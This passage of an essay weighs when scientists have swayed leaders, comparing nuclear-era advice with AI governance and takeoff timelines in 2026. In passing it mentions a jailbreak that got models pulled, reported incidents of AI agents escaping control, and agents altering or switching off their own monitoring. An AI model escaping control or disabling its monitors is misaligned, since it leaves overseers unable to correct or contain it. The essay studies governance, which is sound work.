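A government can intervene quickly in a release. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's restrictions that did not work in general. The two sides reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June.

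Officials ordered this change to the release. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) does not say who found the jailbreak or who advised the officials to act, so the dispute cannot count as an example of scientific influence. The dispute does show that an outsider who persuades the government may be able to affect a release even when the company disagrees.

Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blamed the confusion on the lack of a routine way to share information. Intelligence agencies know which hostile groups are trying to build weapons but cannot easily tell companies. Companies see suspicious behaviour by users but may break export control law by reporting the details. She proposed a permanent centre where people with security clearances from both sides could combine the information. George Kennan faced a similar obstacle in the hydrogen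 bomb debate.

Her proposal also shows the limits of clearance as a remedy. She expects that clearing company staff will be slow and that only a small number of US citizens will qualify, which would exclude many of the researchers who know the models best. But she published it at a good time, in mid-July, when officials were still designing their partnerships with industry. The White House had given them 120 days from early June to arrange these.

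### Letters, papers and dialogues

Public appeals have had more obvious effects on what company leaders say than on what they do. In July 2026 a group made up mostly of AI company employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, put the number of signatories at 1,386. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that they made up about 8 to 10 per cent of the leading companies' staff.

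Like the Chicago scientists who signed Szilard's petition, most of the signatories were helping to build the technology they were worried about. Szilard's petition ended up in a file, but this letter was public from the start, and the signatories' employers could not easily ignore it. The government they addressed did not adopt their view. When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, President Trump disagreed.

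Amodei's call was much closer to what the signatories wanted, and he used almost the same words as the letter. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. He very probably knew about the letter, and the support of so many employees may have made it easier for him to speak. But he also had other reasons, including a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped control. It is uncertain how much his call changed. METR's investigation continued into October and did not find that Anthropic's progress had slowed, though only a few weeks had passed.

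Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper in September, the same month as Amodei's essay. Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the methods behind modern AI but don't work for any of the companies leading its development, so they have exceptional standing but little information about unreleased models. The timing makes their influence hard to separate from that of other events that summer. Altman's pledge, for example, also came in September, but Anthropic's announcement and the Hugging Face inquiry are more likely causes than the paper.

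The International Dialogues on AI Safety are modelled on Pugwash. Since October 2023 they have brought together Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

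AI development has moved closer to that line since the meeting. METR found that people at Anthropic still controlled the research in the autumn of 2026, but that AI caused most of the recent acceleration and might soon contribute more on its own. The participants could reasonably reply that the line has not been crossed. Crediting them with this would require evidence that a company wanted to remove people from the process and held back. A simpler explanation is that the models could not yet do the work alone.

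The AI dialogues also have a harder task than Pugwash had. A Soviet physicist who changed his mind about missile defence could take the argument to the few people who set Soviet policy. A Chinese or American scientist who comes home convinced that AI development should slow down has to persuade a government and several competing companies, which do not send delegates. But Pugwash took nearly thirty years to produce some of its clearest results, which came after Velikhov became an adviser to Gorbachev. Three years of meetings are too few to tell whether any participants in the AI dialogues will gain that kind of access.

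## Why was influence rare, and would the reasons hold in an AI takeoff?

The table compares the main historical cases. Preparation time is how long the advisers spent studying the problem or gaining access before they gave the advice that mattered. Advice-to-decision time starts when they delivered the advice, or when they finished it if it never reached the decision-maker.

| Case | Direction | Standing | Preparation | Advice to decision | Outcome |
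|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein letter, 1939 | Accelerate | Einstein's fame, Sachs's access | 6 years (Szilard) | 10 days | Small committee |
| MAUD report, 1941 | Accelerate | Official committee | 15 months | About 3 months | Larger programme, aimed at a bomb |
| Bohr, 1944 | Restrain | Reputation, cabinet ally | 9 months | 78 days | Refused |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Restrain | Project scientists | 7 months | 44 days | Not followed |
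| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Restrain | None with Truman | 4 months | 8 days | Never reached Truman |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Redirect | Public fame | Weeks | About 10 months | Largely adopted |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Restrain | Committee created by law | Nearly 3 years | 93 days | Rejected |
| U-2, 1954 | Redirect | Route to Eisenhower | 2 years | 19 days | Approved |
| Vietnam sensors, 1966 | Redirect | Commissioned group | 6 years | Weeks | Approved, then used differently |
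| Missile defence, 1964–72 | Restrain | Soviet scientists close to leaders | 7 years | About 8 years | Treaty |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Restrain | Meselson's tie to Kissinger | 6 years | About 2 months | Renounced |
| Toxins, 1970 | Restrain | Same | Over 6 years | 2 to 6 weeks | Renounced |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Restrain | Velikhov's tie to Gorbachev | 3 years | A weekend | Approved |
| Complete test ban, 1995 | Restrain | Commissioned group | 35 years | Under a month | Adopted |

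How quickly the decision came does not separate the successes from the failures. Eisenhower formally approved the U-2 spy plane 19 days after Land's letter, while Roosevelt turned against Bohr's plan 24 days after meeting him. The 1949 committee had almost five times as long as Land and still lost.

Some of these figures depend on which event counts as the decision. The Franck Report's 44 days, for example, end at the bombing order rather than the Interim Committee's earlier recommendation. Eisenhower had probably made up his mind about the U-2 by the time Land wrote his letter, so the 19 days may mostly be the time it took to complete the paperwork.

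Preparation looks more important. All five successful attempts at restraint followed at least three years of preparation, and the four failures followed less. But this comparison is biased in favour of persistence, because a failed attempt counts as preparation if the same scientist later succeeds. President Johnson ignored Meselson's petition, and it counts as preparation only because Nixon later agreed with Meselson. Bohr never succeeded, so his count stops at nine months. The failures also all date from the Second World War and the five years after it, when fear of Germany or the Soviet Union made restraint harder to argue for.

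The table is a set of famous cases, so it cannot give a success rate, but it can help test explanations of why influence was rare.

### Does an adviser have to become the decider?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied the Manhattan Project scientists, chiefly Szilard and Bohr, and concluded that fame, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough, and that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it.

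Bohr's case fits this well, since he had all four advantages and failed. Szilard's work on secrecy in 1940 also fits, since he had much more success with colleagues who controlled their own papers than he ever had with presidents.

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, agrees with Burja and Lerangis about the Manhattan Project but objects to generalising from it. He points to the arms control successes of the early 1970s, including Meselson's. Most of the scientists in the table who succeeded had no authority over the decision, which supports his objection. But his examples don't quite refute the claim, because Burja and Lerangis were writing about reliable influence, and Meselson could not have known in 1963 that a friend from Harvard would be running the president's policy reviews six years later.

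It is easier to defend the weaker claim that advisers need an accurate picture of how an institution makes decisions. Bohr's allies helped him bypass the president's usual advisers on the bomb, while Land's group found an agency that could pay for an aircraft the Air Force did not want. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reach a similar conclusion about the early attempts to control atomic energy. They think technical experts had real power to shape proposals, but that this power depended on the experts' political skill. George Kennan, who met some of the atomic scientists in 1946, reported that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

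In AI, scientists can sometimes become the decision-makers. Anthropic's founders, for example, worked at OpenAI before starting their own company. But a scientist who runs a company also faces competition and the need to raise money, and these pressures may change what he or she decides. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. The company had promised not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. Under the new policy, it would delay only if it was ahead of its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It gave competitive pressure as a reason for the change.

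### Leaders accept advice that suits them

Most leaders in the table took advice that helped them do what they already wanted to do. Roosevelt feared a German bomb, McNamara wanted an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, and Clinton wanted a test ban. Churchill, who rejected Bohr's advice, wanted to keep the bomb British and American.

This explanation fits almost every case, but that is partly because anyone can infer a leader's interests from the decision afterwards. It is more convincing when the leader's wishes were on record beforehand. Eight months before he approved the U-2, Eisenhower told his advisers that he was worried about surprise attack. Kosygin's case fits less well, because his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences five years after he rejected the idea. Soviet leaders may have changed their view of their interests, perhaps with scientists' help.

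Advisers therefore do not always have to find a leader who agrees with them. Meselson appealed to Nixon's existing concern for American security by arguing that biological weapons made the country less secure. Franck's committee made a similar argument, that a surprise attack would start an arms race, but that danger was years away and the war was still going on. In March 1945, Szilard had complained in a passage quoted by CERN Courier that people mostly considered the bomb "from the point of view of its possible use in the present war".

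The explanation applies very well to AI companies, which have followed outsiders' advice to repair safeguards but have not, in any clear public case, given up a major training run.

Competition makes restraint harder still. One government was enough to start an atomic bomb programme, but an adviser who wants to slow AI may have to persuade every leading developer. Suppose there are four, and each has an even chance of accepting any given advice. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts, which is enough to speed up development, is about 94 per cent, but the chance that all four accept, which a halt would require, is only about 6 per cent.

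In practice the companies would not decide independently. One might slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, and a government could order all of them to. So outsiders might do better by helping companies make and check a joint commitment than by asking each one to stop alone.

### Secrecy stops critics more easily than spies

Secrecy explains some of the failures, such as the lateness of the Franck Report and Kennan's inability to judge whether the United States needed a hydrogen bomb. But it does not explain the most important ones. Bohr understood the project well and reached both Roosevelt and Churchill, and the members of the 1949 committee had clearances and most of the relevant facts. Land succeeded even though his project was secret from beginning to end.

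Secrecy did more to decide who won arguments inside the government. Zaidi and Dafoe show how General Groves used his control over information. In late 1944 and early 1945, Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough uranium to build a bomb fairly quickly. Groves disagreed, and his compartmentalisation rules kept them from pressing their case. He was wrong, but in early 1946 Truman still believed, largely because of Groves, that the American monopoly would last a long time.

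Secrecy also kept information from officials with clearances. In January 1946 American military planners assumed they would need 98 bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, plus another 98 in reserve. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year, and the planners did not know how small the stockpile was.

Roosevelt had deliberately kept most scientists out of these discussions. After he approved a larger programme in October 1941, he gave policy to a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists to help build the bomb and not to suggest how to use it. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from scientists. He suggests that the government should have commissioned written advice from them and made clear that it might not follow that advice.

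Meanwhile the Soviet Union learned a great deal. Ord dates the first leak of the MAUD findings to September 1941, before Bush took the British case to Roosevelt. Soviet physicists also noticed in 1940 that the names of prominent American scientists had begun to disappear from the journals, and guessed that the scientists were working on a bomb.

Ord estimates that even a project with the security of Los Alamos would leak its key ideas to a rival between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A company that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards might therefore have almost no time to work on safety before a rival caught up. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work.

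Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, applies a similar argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He argues that training it in secret would raise the risk that people lose control of it and that a few people gain too much power. Very few people would know what the system could do, and the same few would have to judge whether it was trustworthy.

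The obvious objection to publicity is that it helps competitors. Kokotajlo once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not. That seems right about the existence of a powerful system, which a rival could probably discover. But publishing the methods could save a rival months of work. A company could still publish test results, safety arguments and its rules for using the system without explaining how to build it.

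AI is more open than the atomic bomb was, because anyone can try a released model. But outsiders can only study what a company releases, and this would be a bigger problem in a fast takeoff. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, that delay takes up half of a six-month takeoff but only a twentieth of a five-year one.

A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* objected that a secret takeoff assumes a sudden jump in progress, when steady acceleration and plenty of competition seem more likely. Competition would make it harder for one company to get far ahead unnoticed, but it also gives every company a reason to hide its best methods, so outside scientists could face several secret projects instead of one.

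### When experts disagree

If scientists give opposite advice, leaders can follow the advice they prefer, as Truman did over the hydrogen bomb and the Interim Committee did over whether to demonstrate the atomic bomb.

However, the advisers sometimes got their way even when others disagreed. The Air Force had its own experts when it rejected Lockheed's design, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons. In both cases the president had other officials on the scientists' side or was willing to overrule their opponents. Churchill, on the other hand, refused Bohr's plan even though his own scientific adviser supported it. Rival experts made it easier for leaders to do what they wanted, but they probably mattered less than the leaders' own preferences.

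Scientists' influence also depended on what the disagreement was about. They could settle how much thrust a jet engine produces at 70,000 feet, but not how Stalin would respond to an offer.

AI experts disagree about how large the danger is. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that almost anyone could understand how a nuclear weapon might be dangerous, especially after Hiroshima, while the accident risks from AI can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. AI experts also use the same terms differently. Wallsten finds at least four meanings of "AI safety", from research on making systems pursue the intended goals to the design of institutions that would govern their developers, so people can seem to contradict each other when they are discussing different problems.

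This gives a company or president who wants to go ahead plenty of respectable support. It does much less to weaken a narrow finding that others can reproduce, such as a way to switch off a model's monitoring, because an outsider can demonstrate that without settling the argument about AI as a whole. But the decisions that matter most in a takeoff may not be narrow. For example, people who agree on the test results could still disagree about whether to let AI systems design their successors without close supervision, because that also depends on how much danger is acceptable.

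### Communities that reach office

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) explains influence by looking at epistemic communities instead of individual advisers. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Adler argues that an American community of this kind worked out the theory of nuclear arms control. The US government then adopted the community's ideas as the basis for negotiations, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and both governments built them into the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

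Members of the community carried the ideas into government. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, directed the staff of a 1957 study on how to survive a nuclear attack. He concluded that no defence could really protect the American public in a full-scale war, and he then worked on disarmament as a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee.

By this account, even an apparent failure can matter later. Adler counts Szilard among the most influential people in the development of arms control, although Szilard never worked in government. He anticipated the nuclear stalemate about ten years before such ideas became popular, and he was one of the first to oppose missile defences. Other people turned his suggestions into policy.

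The explanation fits the slow successes in the table, especially missile defence and biological weapons, better than it fits the early atomic programmes. Frisch and Peierls were refugees with little standing, but their memorandum led to an official committee within weeks. They needed better-connected colleagues to pass it on.

The hydrogen bomb is harder for Adler's theory to explain, because its opponents formed a fairly close community, held official positions and still lost. Adler could reply that related ideas succeeded twenty years later, but a theory that allows twenty years for success is difficult to disprove. His theory also allows a lot of disagreement within a community. The arms controllers were several factions, united mainly by their opposition to the same people. This suggests that AI researchers could have influence without agreeing on everything, but this looseness makes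 it harder to tell who belongs to a community and whether the community caused a result.

AI has the beginnings of such a community, with members in companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Its main problem may be a lack of time. Wallsten estimates that RAND, the American research institute, and its associates took about fifteen years to develop concepts such as deterrence and crisis stability. He proposes a similar institute for AI, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year, which would not need access to companies' models. He thinks the work would take a decade or more.

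Such institutions can also disappear. Wallsten notes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, and that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. He proposes a permanent endowment partly to prevent this. An institute founded just before a takeoff would be independent, but it might not have produced anything yet.

### Is the nuclear comparison any good?

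*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is harder to detect, that private companies develop most of it, and that its progress is fast and hard to predict.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are very different. It can supply concepts, help people avoid repeating policies that failed, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, people can still learn from finding out why.

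This is a good defence of the comparison for those purposes, but predicting whether leaders will listen to scientists requires a closer match in how people make the decisions. A small group of leaders who fear a rival and control the information might treat advisers in much the same way in both cases, even though uranium and software have little in common.

By that standard, AI in 2026 is only a partial match. Governments controlled the atomic bomb from the start, whereas companies are building AI, and their investors, customers and employees can put pressure on their leaders. AI researchers who disagree with those leaders can take their skills to a competitor, which engineers on Groves's atomic bomb project could not do. This gives employees some power, though a departure may leave the company with fewer people who share the concern.

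AI also lacks an event like Hiroshima. The atomic scientists became influential in Congress partly because everyone had just learned what the bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that other technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them.

Private control might not last. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario where the US executive branch brings AGI development into one project under its own control. The Defense Production Act might allow this, since it lets the president direct the supply of materials and services and require companies to accept national defence contracts. Without formally nationalising a company, the government could make it practically impossible to train leading models elsewhere by taking most of the available computing power for its own project.

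AI would then look much more like the Manhattan Project. Outside scientists would have one decision-maker to persuade instead of several competing companies, and an order to slow down would apply to everyone in the country. But they would probably need clearances, and an official in Groves's position could decide what the president heard. A foreign competitor would give the president the same reason Truman had for refusing.

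### How long might a takeoff last?

Published estimates of how long an AI takeoff would last differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because people measure different things. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, AI goes from outperforming the best human programmers to far exceeding people at everything in about nine months.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He thought there was roughly a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than three months, a 25 per cent chance of less than a year, 50 per cent of less than three years and 80 per cent of less than ten. By these figures, takeoffs of six months and five years are both quite possible.

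The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy much more slowly, over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They focus more on effects on society than on progress inside laboratories, so they could be right even if the models improved very quickly.

The next table sets historical delays, and METR's 2026 investigation at Anthropic, against takeoffs of six months (183 days) and five years (1,826 days).

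| Activity | Time taken | Share of six months | Share of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's letter to approval | 19 days | 10% | 1% |
| JASON summer study | 6 weeks | 23% | 2% |
| METR's investigation at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 42% | 4% |
| 1949 report to Truman's decision | 93 days | 51% | 5% |
| Atomic energy bill to signed law | About 10 months | 167% | 17% |
| Land's preparation | 2 years | 400% | 40% |
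| Meselson's preparation | 6 years | 1,200% | 120% |
| RAND's development of nuclear strategy | 15 years | 3,000% | 300% |

Suppose a scientist decides on the first day of a takeoff that companies should not let AI agents change the systems that monitor those agents. She has no access to the companies' leaders. If she needs two years to prepare and 19 days to get a decision, as Land did, she succeeds on day 749. That leaves nearly three years for the rule to help in a five-year takeoff, but it is a year and a half after a six-month takeoff ends.

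If she had prepared beforehand, she could get a decision on day 19 of either takeoff. If the decision took as long as Truman's, she would get it on day 93, which is early in a five-year takeoff but just past the middle of a six-month one. If both takeoffs bring the same total change, each day of the fast one brings as much as ten days of the slow one, so waiting 93 days in the fast one would be like waiting two and a half years in the slow one.

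Leaks would also matter more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Ord expects secrets to leak within two years at most, which would give rivals time to catch up in a five-year takeoff. If the takeoff lasted only six months, a company might keep its lead until the end, so fear of losing it would be a weaker reason to refuse a short delay.

In a six-month takeoff, outside scientists would have to rely mostly on access they already had. Embedded evaluators could report a problem within weeks, and employees could raise one the same day. An official adviser who already had the president's trust might get an answer as fast as Land did. Scientists in rival countries could also help if they already knew each other and had someone like Velikhov close to their leaders. Companies and governments could also agree in advance on what they would do if a test showed a particular danger. Advisers would then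 have done their persuading before the takeoff, and would only need to show that the agreed condition had been met.

Five years would also be long enough to pass new laws and for advisers who started with no access to gain it. Scientists could set up an official committee and build a track record through it before the final decisions. A new research institute might produce some useful ideas, but probably not a body of theory like RAND's. Unofficial diplomacy would need to start early, because Pugwash had been meeting for seven years before Millionshchikov changed his mind about missile defence.

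One objection to this comparison is that the length of a takeoff matters less than the date of the irreversible decision, which could come in the second month of a five-year takeoff. Another is that people might disagree about when the takeoff began. METR's findings suggest that progress at Anthropic sped up in October 2025, so some of the time scientists hope to use to prepare may already have passed.

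Delays in an AI takeoff could also be shorter or longer than the historical ones. Truman took three months partly because nothing forced him to decide sooner, and a company that feared a competitor might decide in an afternoon. But a leader who took a warning seriously could pause the work and give advisers more time. AI systems might speed up the advisers' analysis, though probably with some loss of judgement, as METR and Redwood found in the Hugging Face inquiry.

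The bombing of Hiroshima was also irreversible, while many decisions about AI can be reversed. For example, the two Anthropic models that the US government forced offline in June 2026 were back online within three weeks. An outsider who fails to change one release can try again with the next, as long as the company still controls the model. But once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can take the model back.
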